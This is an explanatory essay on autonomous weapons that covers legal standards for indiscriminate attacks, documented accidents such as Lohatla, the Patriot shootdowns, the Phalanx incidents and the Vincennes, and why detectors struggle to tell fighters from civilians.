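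### How many failures are too many?

Neither the Protocol nor the Geneva draft gives a failure rate above which a weapon becomes indiscriminate. Trial judges at the ICTY applied a numerical standard to artillery, but the appeal judges rejected it.

Forces under the Croatian general Ante Gotovina shelled Knin and three other towns in 1995. The judges at his trial assumed that any shell landing within 200 metres of a military target had been deliberately aimed at it, and they treated shells that landed farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. Witnesses had given margins of error ranging from 18 metres for some guns under particular conditions to 400 metres for a first shot. Gotovina's lawyers argued that malfunctioning guns or ammunition, among other things, could explain the distant impacts. In the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač* (2012), the appeal judges agreed unanimously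 that the 200-metre standard had no basis in the evidence, but they did not set another. By three to two, they also found that even the most distant impacts did not prove unlawful shelling, partly because the gunners might have been firing at moving military vehicles.

The case was about proving what gunners had intended, so it doesn't rule out a numerical limit on a weapon's failures. But it suggests that a limit would have to come from evidence about the particular weapon, its range and the conditions of use. The limit also changes over time, so a failure rate that is tolerable in 2026 may be too high by 2040. Schmitt notes that many of the bombs dropped from high altitude in the Second World War would count as indiscriminate today, because weapons have become more accurate.

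A single number would also have to be a rate of something, such as deaths per launch. Suppose a munition attacks the wrong object once in 100 launches and kills ten civilians when it does. On average, it kills 0.1 civilians per launch. Article 51 doesn't prescribe how to calculate expected harm, but a commander who used this average might well find it acceptable for destroying a tank. An army that launched 5,000 of these munitions in such conditions should expect about 50 wrong attacks and 500 dead civilians, even though each launch would have been judged proportionate. Proportionality applies to one attack at a time, so it is poorly suited to catching a rare fault in a weapon that an army uses in large numbers.

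Precautions are better suited to this, because an army's obligations change as it learns from early failures. In the Martić case, the judges stressed that news reports had shown the effects of the first day's rockets before more were fired on the second day. Similarly, an army that knows its munition misidentifies buses as troop carriers can hardly call the next strike on a bus an accident.

### The drones near Bakhmut

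In a test in Ukraine, by contrast, the machines apparently worked. New Scientist first reported the test on 10 June 2026 in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Ukrainian forces tried out drones with a "Terminator mode" around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut. They sent ten quadcopters, which killed at least two Russian soldiers.

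The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said the drones had no video feed or other link to their operators, and that his company had not repeated the trial. AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as expecting that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead".

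If he described the test accurately, nothing malfunctioned. The drones searched their assigned area and killed people they found there, as their maker expected. If the people who launched them had good reason to believe that only enemy fighters were in the area, the attack was much like shelling a trench, and it may have been lawful as far as civilians are concerned. But a civilian who had stayed behind would presumably have died too, and so might a soldier who was trying to surrender. The launch crew could control who was attacked only by choosing the area and time in advance, and it could not correct a mistake after launch. It is unclear from the published remarks what anyone checked beforehand.

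Releasing the same drones in an inhabited town would be an indiscriminate attack even if they worked as designed. Making them more reliable would make them more likely to kill civilians. Preventing malfunctions protects bystanders only if the weapon's instructions exclude them as targets.

### When the police use the weapon

The stricter rules for police rest on the right to life. A killing by the police violates that right unless the force was necessary, proportionate and a last resort to protect life. Human Rights Watch takes these requirements from United Nations standards of 1979 and 1990. The 1990 standards let officers use firearms to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest a person who presents such a danger or stop that person's escape.

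Under these rules, whether an attack is indiscriminate matters less, because the police must justify lethal force against each person they shoot. They can't shoot someone on sight as an enemy, or weigh a bystander's life against a military advantage. A target profile such as "person holding a gun" is not enough, because the police need to know whether this particular person is about to hurt someone. An army might defend a weapon with a high failure rate by using it only in an empty desert, but the police can't do that because they work where people live.

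ED-209 would break these rules even if it worked properly. Kinney's pistol threatens only a robot, and damage to company property does not justify killing a man. Human Rights Watch also warns that people may not know how to behave in front of an armed machine, and that the machine may treat their fear as a threat. Even a much better robot would have trouble judging whether Kinney is a threat as he stumbles about and his colleagues push him away.

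The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, recommends that states not operate autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement, in war or in peace, unless someone has established that their use conforms with the right to life. Under that standard, Omni Consumer Products, the company in the film RoboCop, would have to prove that using ED-209 conforms with that right before sending it on patrol in Detroit.

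## What happened when automated weapons failed

Automated weapons have killed people by mistake since at least the 1980s, and many of the known victims were on the side using the weapon. Few of these weapons were autonomous when they killed, and in several cases a person gave the fatal order. The accidents are still the best available evidence of how autonomous weapons fail and whether people have time to intervene.

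### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise at Lohatla, an army training ground in the Northern Cape. A computer can aim this gun, an Oerlikon GDF Mk V with two 35 mm barrels, but the crews had set it to manual and were firing at ground targets.

As defence minister, Lekota gave parliament the official account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). Eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart. The one on the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung all the way to the left until it pointed along the row, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shells in under a second. Besides the nine dead, 15 soldiers were injured.

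The first press reports were more dramatic. Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, described a "computerised" gun that swung wildly and sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while an officer tried to stop it. A week later The Register, in *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007), asked whether a software glitch was to blame. The official figures don't agree with each other either. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) put the burst at an eighth of a second, long enough for a barrel with a rate of about 550 shells a minute to fire one. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, gave eight shells in two seconds. In all of these versions, nobody could have reacted in time.

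In the gun's electric mode, a computer keeps the barrels within boundaries that the crew sets beforehand. In manual mode the crew clamps the barrels in position instead, so those boundaries presumably gave no protection that morning. Physical end-stops might have stopped the gun. Richard Young, the head of a defence IT company, told Engelbrecht that they would have kept it from turning too far and also cut its electrical and hydraulic systems. From what Young had learned, they were not in place.

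An army board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that the connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The army examined its 48 guns and found sheared pins in ten. The board recommended a redesign and a new round of operational testing, in which typical users test the weapon in realistic conditions. The police also ruled out software and negligence.

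Young disagreed about the negligence. He had earlier told ITWeb that he had seen one of these guns go out of control several times during trials. The testers had strung a rope between two steel poles to hold it, and the gun knocked the poles down. He had also heard that Oerlikon warned against putting the gun under fully automatic control. His complaint about the end-stops is compatible with the board's finding, since a broken pin could have set the gun turning and missing end-stops could have let it turn too far. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because, according to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, the ministry treated the inquiry report as too sensitive to publish, even though a later defence minister confirmed it was complete.

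If the board was right, Lohatla was a common-cause breakdown, because every gun of the type had the same weak part. Two days before the accident, another battery had fired 500 to 800 shells from each of eight guns in the same exercise without trouble. Those thousands of shots had not revealed the danger, yet about a fifth of the army's guns turned out to have broken pins.

### Two friendly aircraft over Iraq

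The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer sorts what the radar detects into classes such as "aircraft" or "ballistic missile". In one mode an operator approves each launch, while in another the system fires by itself unless somebody stops it.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew believed the missile was heading toward them, had about a minute to decide, and fired.

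The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported several causes in 2004. Engineers had based the classification criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so the criteria were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably lost power. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another unit and had a poor picture of the airspace. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

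The main problem in this case was that the software's criteria were too broad. The software applied them correctly, and the only part that had apparently broken was in the victim's aircraft.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because several Patriot radars were operating close together and interfering with one another. Scharre reconstructs what happened next in his book *Army of None* (2018). The unit had left the system in automatic firing mode and relied on keeping the launchers on standby to prevent a launch. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. Nobody ordered the crew to fire, but once the launchers were ready, the system fired automatically, and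 the missiles' seekers found White's aircraft.

White was killed because the radar picture was wrong and the system was in the wrong firing mode. Correcting either error would have saved him. The crew was nominally in the loop, since a person had to ready the launchers, but that person did not know what effect that would have.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a January 2005 report. The panel criticised the system's equipment for telling friend from foe, the poor sharing of information between units, and the largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software. The designers had expected heavy missile attacks that would leave crews no time to question the system, but in 2003 there were many friendly aircraft overhead. The panel wanted operators to have more control, although experiments have shown that people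 who supervise a usually reliable machine tend to accept its errors.

The panel also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units. That probably gave the Patriots millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a very rare error was likely to happen.

### Ship guns that hit their own side

The Phalanx, a gun that defends ships, fires at least 50 rounds a second. In October 1989 the USS El Paso fired one at a target drone during an exercise off the American east coast. The gun hit the drone, then fired at the wreck as it fell. Rounds struck the bridge of the USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer. The accident is the nearest real parallel to the scene in RoboCop where the robot ED-209 keeps shooting a man who is already dead. The gun apparently worked as designed, but its design did not distinguish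 a falling wreck from an attacking missile well enough, and nothing kept it from firing while a friendly ship was behind the target.

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired missiles towards the battleship USS Missouri. The Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallised strips that confuses radar. On the frigate USS Jarrett, a few kilometres away, a Phalanx gun in automatic mode locked onto the chaff and fired. Four rounds hit the Missouri but killed nobody. This is the usual official account, although some people familiar with the incident doubt that the gun would have classified chaff as a threat. If the account is right, this was another case of poor fit, and blocking the gun from firing in the Missouri's direction would have prevented it.

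The third accident happened in June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific. An American A-6 Intruder was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri to shoot at. The ship's Phalanx shot down the aircraft instead, having either locked onto it directly or followed the tow cable up from the target. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early, before the aircraft was out of the gun's reach. Once the gun was firing, there was hardly time to correct the mistake.

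### The airliner and the cruiser

In the deadliest case involving an automated weapon system, the machine's main readings were right. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system combined radar tracking with missile control. Aegis has an automatic mode, but the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire.

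The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The crew took it for an F-14 fighter diving towards the ship. Recordings from Aegis showed that the aircraft was climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members had called out falling altitudes. One operator had also reported a military code, probably because he had left his equipment pointed at the airport, where it picked up a different aircraft. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort what they saw without noticing.

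Anyone who read the altitude correctly and persuaded the captain could have prevented the attack, and the crew had about seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and the launch. But the large displays in front of the captain did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and Fogarty recommended changing them. Later analysts also noted that Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a distant aircraft that was descending. Someone who asked about the old number would have received correct information about the distant aircraft instead of the airliner.

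In the terms used above, the shooting down of the Airbus was a misunderstanding between operators and machine, made worse by displays that suited the situation poorly. A computer applying a simple rule against firing at climbing aircraft with civilian codes would have spared the Airbus. But in the Tornado case, the computer supplied the wrong classification and the crew accepted it. Neither case shows that people or machines are better in general at deciding when to fire. In both, the people who had to decide couldn't easily find out that their understanding of the situation was wrong.

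### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The fullest account is Kramer (2026), *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, in The New York Times. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians.

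Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that Russian operators launched a group of about six drones at a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. None of the drones transmitted radio signals. The software on one of them, a cheap fixed-wing drone called a Molniya, was supposed to find a target near the station. The drone instead crashed into an apartment building's wall, and the blast hit people who had taken shelter there. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, Roman Karpiy, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, who was 19 and studying accounting, died of their injuries.

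Reports from the day differ. Pryamyi's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* quoted the regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, as saying that a drone had hit the station's grounds and damaged cars there. He reported two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy. The number of attacks may explain part of the confusion. IRTAFAX, in *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви*, reported that Russian forces had been attacking petrol stations in the city since the morning, and that Ukrainian defenders had brought down 58 drones over Zaporizhzhia within a day. The later investigation, which places the drone at the wall, was more thorough and is probably the better account of where it ended up.

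Ukrainian investigators had unusually good evidence because the Russians had not encrypted the drone's computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin. But the data on it showed only part of what happened, and the investigators inferred the rest.

| Claim about the drone | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| It carried pictures of the terrain, to keep it on course | Ukrainian officials say they read this from the computer |
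| Its makers had trained it to recognise and attack certain objects, such as propane tanks | Ukrainian officials say they read this from the code |
| Drones of this type carry a Jetson Orin | Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model |
| It had no link to an operator | Investigators inferred this from missing antennas and radio silence |
| It chose its final target by itself | Investigators inferred this from the code and the missing link |
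| It was heading for propane tanks | Experts and officials consider this "most likely" |

The inference that no operator was steering seems solid. But Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna does not prove that a drone picks its own targets, because it could also be following a fixed route. The code is much stronger evidence, but it shows only what the drone could do, and nobody has published a record of what its camera picked out in the last seconds. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) also notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the Times article. All the information from the drone's computer comes from officials of a country at war with the drone's owner. They have a motive to stress the weapon's horror, but the details are specific and fit what reporters saw in the other two drones.

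If the drone was heading for the propane tanks, its recognition software had worked, because its makers had trained it to look for such tanks. The deaths would then have come from a guidance failure, in which the drone hit a building on the way to its target. The software could instead have made a recognition mistake, such as taking something on the wall for a tank, but Kramer describes a drone that crashed while trying to navigate to the station, which makes a guidance failure more likely. It is unknown whether a part broke or the software could not cope with a building in its path, so the malfunction could be a breakdown or a case of poor fit.

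Even a drone with perfect guidance would have blown up propane tanks at a petrol station in a city, in the afternoon, with customers nearby. That could easily have killed more than three people, so the order to attack the station explains the deaths better than the malfunction does. The order is very unlikely to have been a mistake. *РФ вгатила по заправці у Запоріжжі*, published by TSN, cites a report in Le Monde that Russian drones had targeted more than 150 petrol stations in two months. Some may have had military uses. TSN also quotes a Ukrainian drone commander who had forbidden his soldiers to meet at stations near the front. But an attacker would still have to establish that a particular station was a military target and weigh the expected civilian deaths, and the published accounts contain no sign that anyone did.

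Because the drone was autonomous, it sent no radio signals for the detectors many Ukrainians rely on to pick up, and there was no radio link for Ukraine to jam. Three days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had warned that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia on a large scale and that a detector no longer helped, as Kostenko (2026) reported in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*. An operator watching through the camera might have steered around the building or called off the attack on seeing people, but might equally have steered into the tanks if ordered to.

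The strike was part of a series of trials. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in the city since May, and some came down without exploding. Ukraine has run its own tests in Russian-occupied Crimea, against fuel stores and military equipment. Its former defence minister said these tests killed no civilians, according to Digital Trends.

### Accidents in trials

Most trials take place on closed ranges, where a failure is less likely to kill bystanders or become public. The known accidents of 2025 involved drone boats more than guns. In August 2025, Reuters reported on a US Navy test off California in which a software fault stalled one drone boat. A second boat ran into its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Nobody was hurt. Some weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and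 threw its captain into the water, and others rescued him. Reuters' sources blamed both human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software. The components may each have met their own specifications but failed when combined.

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats running software from the defence company Anduril had stopped responding to commands during an earlier Navy exercise. The boats rejected the inputs and idled, as designed. The fallback worked in that no boat attacked anything, but a fleet of motionless boats is a hazard to other ships, and sailors who took part warned of a risk to life. Stopping may suit a gun on land but not a boat in a shipping lane. The newspaper also reported that a trial of Anduril's Anvil, a drone that rams other drones, started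 a fire of about nine hectares in Oregon. Anduril regards such failures as a normal part of development.

These accidents are evidence about the software faults, control links and fallbacks that armed versions of the same vehicles would share, though none involved a machine choosing a wrong target.

### What the record can show

These cases show that every broad kind of malfunction has happened to real automated weapons. A part broke at Lohatla, the Patriot's criteria were too broad for Iraq, and a crew near Karbala misunderstood its own settings. In most of the cases, someone present had the authority to stop the weapon but lacked either the time or an accurate understanding of the situation. Some theorists think such accidents are inevitable in complex systems, but a few cases can't establish that.

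Nobody can calculate a single failure rate from them either, because the same accidents look frequent or rare depending on what one compares them with. In 2003 Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so two of the eleven real objects they engaged, or 18 per cent, were friendly. Compared with the 41,000 sorties flown, the two losses come to about one in 20,000. The rate is lower still if one counts the millions of occasions on which a Patriot could have made the mistake.

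For most weapons, even these rough totals are missing. Armed forces don't publish how many hours their Phalanx guns have spent in automatic mode without hitting a friendly ship. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that the number of successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, according to Hindustan Times, but calculating an error rate would require counts of launches and wrong hits. Those strikes also mostly involved drones that stay locked on a target a pilot has chosen, so they would be weak evidence about drones that choose their own targets.

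The known cases are also a skewed sample. Armies investigate most thoroughly when a weapon kills their own soldiers or allies, which is one reason friendly fire dominates the record. When a weapon kills civilians in enemy territory, there may be no inquiry, or the other side may have to run one from the wreckage. Some uses stay hidden for years, as the Ukrainian drone test near Chasiv Yar did. If those drones had killed a civilian, outsiders might never have learned of it. A drone that explodes properly usually destroys much of the evidence of how it chose its target, so investigators learn most from the ones that fail to detonate.

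## How a weapon tells fighters from civilians

The Patriot computer made a recognition error when it classified a British Tornado jet as a missile. Telling fighters from civilians is harder than telling aircraft from missiles, because fighters and civilians can look alike and the same person can be a lawful target one moment and protected the next.

### From image to shot

Suppose a drone searches a hillside for enemy soldiers with an ordinary camera. Its software goes through roughly these steps many times a second:

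1. The camera delivers a picture, which the software handles as a grid of numbers for the colour and brightness of each pixel.
2. A detector, usually a neural network that has learned from many labelled pictures, draws boxes around the parts that resemble its training examples.
3. The network gives each box a raw score for every label it knows, such as "soldier", "civilian" and "background".
4. A formula turns the raw scores into a confidence between 0 and 1 for each label.
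5. The software compares the confidence for "soldier" with a threshold that people have set beforehand. Above the threshold, the box counts as a target and the weapon may fire.

The fourth step commonly uses a formula called the softmax, which raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total. Raw scores of 6 for "soldier", 1 for "civilian" and 0 for "background" give a confidence of 0.99 for "soldier". The formula only compares the labels with one another, so if the box contains a scarecrow and no label covers scarecrows, "soldier" may still get nearly all the confidence.

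Confidence scores also mean different things in different systems. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors that look for people in aerial photographs. It set each detector's threshold at the score that best balanced missed people against false alarms in clear pictures. On the same photographs, the threshold was 0.99 for one detector and 0.45 for another. It is therefore hard to judge how safe a rule such as "fire only above 0.9" is without knowing the detector.

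The people in those photographs were also small. Most covered no more than 96 by 96 pixels in a picture of 4,000 by 3,000, less than a thousandth of its area. That may be enough to find a person but not to show what the person is holding.

### Why a tank is easier than a person

A weapon can recognise a tank by its shape, heat pattern and radar reflection, which few civilian objects share and which the tank keeps whatever its crew is doing. A radar is even easier to recognise because it broadcasts its own signal. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) noted that existing autonomous weapons generally recognised such objects with fairly simple sensors and software.

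Recognising an object isn't enough to determine whether an army may attack it. The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2012) points out in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that the Harpy, a loitering munition that seeks radars, cannot tell whether a radar is on an anti-aircraft station or a school roof. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, which defends autonomous weapons, accepts that some anti-tank weapons might attack heavy construction vehicles.

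Even vehicles are hard to recognise in small or poor pictures. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of detectors, trained only on civilian pictures, on military footage from France and Norway. They measured average precision, which rises as a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms, up to 100 per cent for no mistakes. The best scores were about 27 per cent from the air and 30 per cent from the ground. On a stricter version of the measure, which requires the detector to draw a more exact box around each object, none passed 10 per cent for small objects seen from the air. Some of the errors hardly matter in practice, such as a box that left out a tank's gun barrel. Detectors trained on military pictures should do considerably better, and Liezenga and colleagues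 conclude that such training is still crucial.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) found that picture quality greatly affected how well a vision-language model, which links pictures to words, sorted military vehicles into types such as trucks and self-propelled artillery. They tested it on three videos of the war in Ukraine. The model was right 81 per cent of the time in one video and 88 per cent in another, but only 45 per cent in the third.

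A person's appearance reveals even less about whether they are a lawful target. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by the British campaign group Article 36, restates the rule that civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. In a civil war, a man with a rifle may be a fighter, a night watchman or a farmer guarding his goats. Someone who phones in targets for a mortar may be taking a direct part, but from above they look like anyone else making a phone call.

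Vision-language models might help in such cases because they can take in a whole scene and answer questions about it. In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), the best models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 55 to 65 on one set of pictures. Current models are much better with images, but there seems to be no good public test of how reliably they tell armed people from unarmed ones in drone footage. Spotting the weapon would also be only part of the task. Human Rights Watch notes that companies already sell video software that they say detects weapons, and warns that it may miss clues such as tone of voice or facial expression.

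### When a target stops being a target

When Kinney drops his pistol, he no longer matches ED-209's target profile, but the robot does not detect the change. In war, the same mistake would kill soldiers who are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight because they have surrendered or are too wounded or sick to defend themselves.

A weapon can miss such a change if its rule looks for the wrong thing. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow suggests that a machine might identify enemy troops by looking for a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. A man who has just dropped his rifle at his feet would still fit that rule. Sparrow himself stresses that a machine must recognise what people are doing as well as what they are.

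Another cause is delay. Detectors make brief mistakes, so designers often average their confidence over many pictures. This prevents some wrong attacks but makes the weapon slower to recognize surrender. If the software averages the last 60 pictures at 30 a second, the average takes about a second to fall by half after someone drops a gun. A delay this short can't explain ED-209's mistake, since Kinney stood unarmed for most of 20 seconds.

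*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* is optimistic that machines can identify surrendering soldiers. The law protects soldiers who clearly express their intention to give up, so a machine only has to recognise accepted signals, such as raised hands or a white flag, and some existing systems already recognise such gestures. Sparrow is more doubtful, because the signals vary between countries and kinds of unit, and soldiers can fake them. If a drone spares everyone with raised hands, enemy soldiers may raise their hands whenever it appears and pick up their rifles when it leaves. Designers would then be tempted to set a stricter test for surrender, which would endanger soldiers who really were surrendering.

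Surrender is also easier to recognise when it comes from a tank or ship. A tank crew that gives up typically turns the turret to the rear, opens the hatches and climbs out, and a submarine surfaces under a white flag. Sparrow thinks machines could recognise both. He also considers giving soldiers radio beacons that signal surrender, but militias are unlikely to carry them, and a soldier who had lost his beacon could not surrender.

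*The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, from DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of armed forces, divides surrender into an attempt, its processing by the other side, and its completion. A small drone might recognise the attempt, but it cannot take anyone prisoner. Sparrow notes that soldiers whom nobody comes to collect might rejoin the fight after a while, and that their opponents might come to distrust every surrender to a machine.

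Wounded soldiers may be unable to signal anything. The law protects those whom an attacker should recognise as incapacitated, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that what an attacker should recognise depends on what the attacker can know. An infantryman in a trench can hear a man screaming, while a pilot overhead cannot, so the law requires less of the pilot. By the same reasoning, it would require less of a drone with a poor camera. That could reward an army for buying cheap sensors, although the duty to take feasible precautions works against this.

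Lying still also makes a person harder to find. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) flew a camera drone over a trail and ran two detectors on the footage. From 117 metres, the better detector had a walking person among its 16 most confident detections in up to 92 per cent of pictures. For a motionless person in earth-coloured clothes, at 30 to 117 metres, neither detector did so in more than 7.5 per cent. A drone that fails to detect a wounded man won't aim at him, but it also can't account for him when it attacks something beside him.

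### Twenty fighters among a thousand people

A highly accurate system can still flag as many civilians as fighters. Suppose 1,000 people are in view, 20 of them fighters, and the system flags 95 per cent of fighters and 2 per cent of civilians. It will flag 19 fighters and about 20 of the 980 civilians. If the weapon attacks everyone it flags, about half of its victims will be civilians.

The reason is the base rate, the share of fighters among the people in view. Civilians outnumber fighters by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of civilians produces as many flags as correctly flagging most of the fighters.

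With a higher threshold, the weapon mistakes fewer civilians for fighters but fails to recognize more fighters. The size of each change depends on how the confidence scores are distributed. The table assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that the second row matches the example.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Fighters missed | Civilians flagged | Civilians among those flagged |
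|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.6 | 0.4 | 49 | 71% |
| As in the example | 19 | 1 | 19.6 | 51% |
| Higher | 17.4 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 22% |
| High | 14.6 | 5.4 | 1 | 6% |
| Very high | 9.8 | 10.2 | 0.1 | 1% |

At first, raising the threshold spares many civilians and misses few additional fighters. Raising it from the example to "higher" spares about 15 civilians and misses fewer than two additional fighters. Raising it from "high" to "very high" spares about one civilian and misses almost five more fighters, so a commander under pressure may well refuse to go that far.

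Real systems probably do worse than the bottom rows suggest, because some civilians resemble fighters so closely that a higher threshold doesn't exclude them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* describes a hypothetical drone that mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. If a drone gives a cleaner with a mop the same score as a soldier with a rifle, no threshold can separate them.

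The 2 per cent applies to one look at each person. If a drone looked at the same 980 civilians ten times and its errors were independent, it would flag about 18 per cent of them, or nearly 180 people, at least once. The errors wouldn't be fully independent, since the same cleaner would carry the same mop each time, but a weapon that searches for hours still has more chances to make a mistake than one that searches for a minute.

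Changing where the weapon is used can help more than changing its detector. If 980 of the 1,000 people were fighters and 20 were civilians, the same system with the same threshold would flag, on average, 931 fighters and 0.4 civilians.

### Why errors grow in the field

The 95 and 2 per cent in the example would normally come from a test, and they get worse when conditions differ from those in the test. Snow, smoke, unfamiliar terrain and a muddy or cracked lens all change the camera's image. Clothing also changes, as when soldiers put on white camouflage in winter or civilians wear old army jackets.

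Most of the public evidence about detecting people from the air comes from search and rescue. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of the field, found that most aerial image datasets that label only humans are for search and rescue. Rescue detectors don't have to tell fighters from civilians, so their results cover only the first part of a weapon's task, which is detecting people.

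Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested three detectors, which found between 75 and 89 per cent of the people in clear pictures. When the researchers altered the pictures to imitate severe dust, the detectors found between 5 and 16 per cent. In a simulated dim dusk, with less than a twentieth of the original light, none of them found anyone. One detector found only 2 of 759 people in real photographs taken at dusk or at night. Those photographs showed cities, while the detector had been trained on daylight rescue scenes, so darkness was not the only difficulty.

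Glare instead raised one detector's false alarms from 33 to 655 across 862 pictures. In a weapon that fires at people, each false alarm could cause a shot at a reflection and endanger anyone nearby.

A detector that misses people in the dark gives no warning, because its output is the same as for an empty field. A weapon can't aim at people it hasn't detected, but it can still hit them when it fires at something else. If it targets vehicles and holds its fire when it detects civilians nearby, it may still detect a vehicle in the dark and fire because it missed the civilians beside it.

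Good test results can also mislead when the test is too easy. Venkat and Anjali found that 66 of the 103 test pictures in one release of a well-known rescue collection were exact copies of training pictures. They also report that other researchers ran a detector on 18,759 pictures from the search for a missing woman, Patricia Wu-Murad. The detector had found 84 per cent of people on the standard test, but in the real search it produced no useful lead, missed members of the search team and labelled bushes and rocks as people.

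In war, people will also try to fool the software. Sharkey notes that British teenagers defeated surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. In an experiment described in Popular Science, researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and the software identified the apple as an iPod. Soldiers could use such tricks to hide, or to make a civilian vehicle look like a target and then blame their enemy for attacking it.

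### Calibration, unfamiliar inputs and declining to decide

A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 detections with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. Many neural networks are overconfident. Engineers often correct this by dividing all the raw scores by the same number, which they choose using labelled pictures the network did not learn from. If that number is 3, the raw scores of 6, 1 and 0 from the earlier example become 2, 0.33 and 0, and the confidence for "soldier" falls from 0.99 to 0.76.

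Calibration makes a network's confidence score better match how often it is right, but doesn't help it tell fighters from civilians. It also depends on the base rate, which is the share of fighters among the people the system sees. Suppose engineers calibrate a system on pictures in which half the people are fighters. Among those pictures, a person scored 0.9 is nine times as likely to be a fighter as a civilian. In a crowd with 49 civilians for every fighter, the same score gives odds of 9 to 49, or about a 16 per cent chance that the person is a fighter.

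Thresholds don't transfer well between places either. Venkat and Anjali set a standard detector's threshold to allow a chosen number of false alarms at one location, but at new locations it produced 1.7 to 3.4 times the allowed number. They then had a larger model on the ground re-examine the drone's 16 best candidates in each picture. This raised the share of people found from 44.9 to 53.7 per cent, but any reduction in false alarms was too uncertain to count on. Re-examination also needs a radio link, which an enemy may jam.

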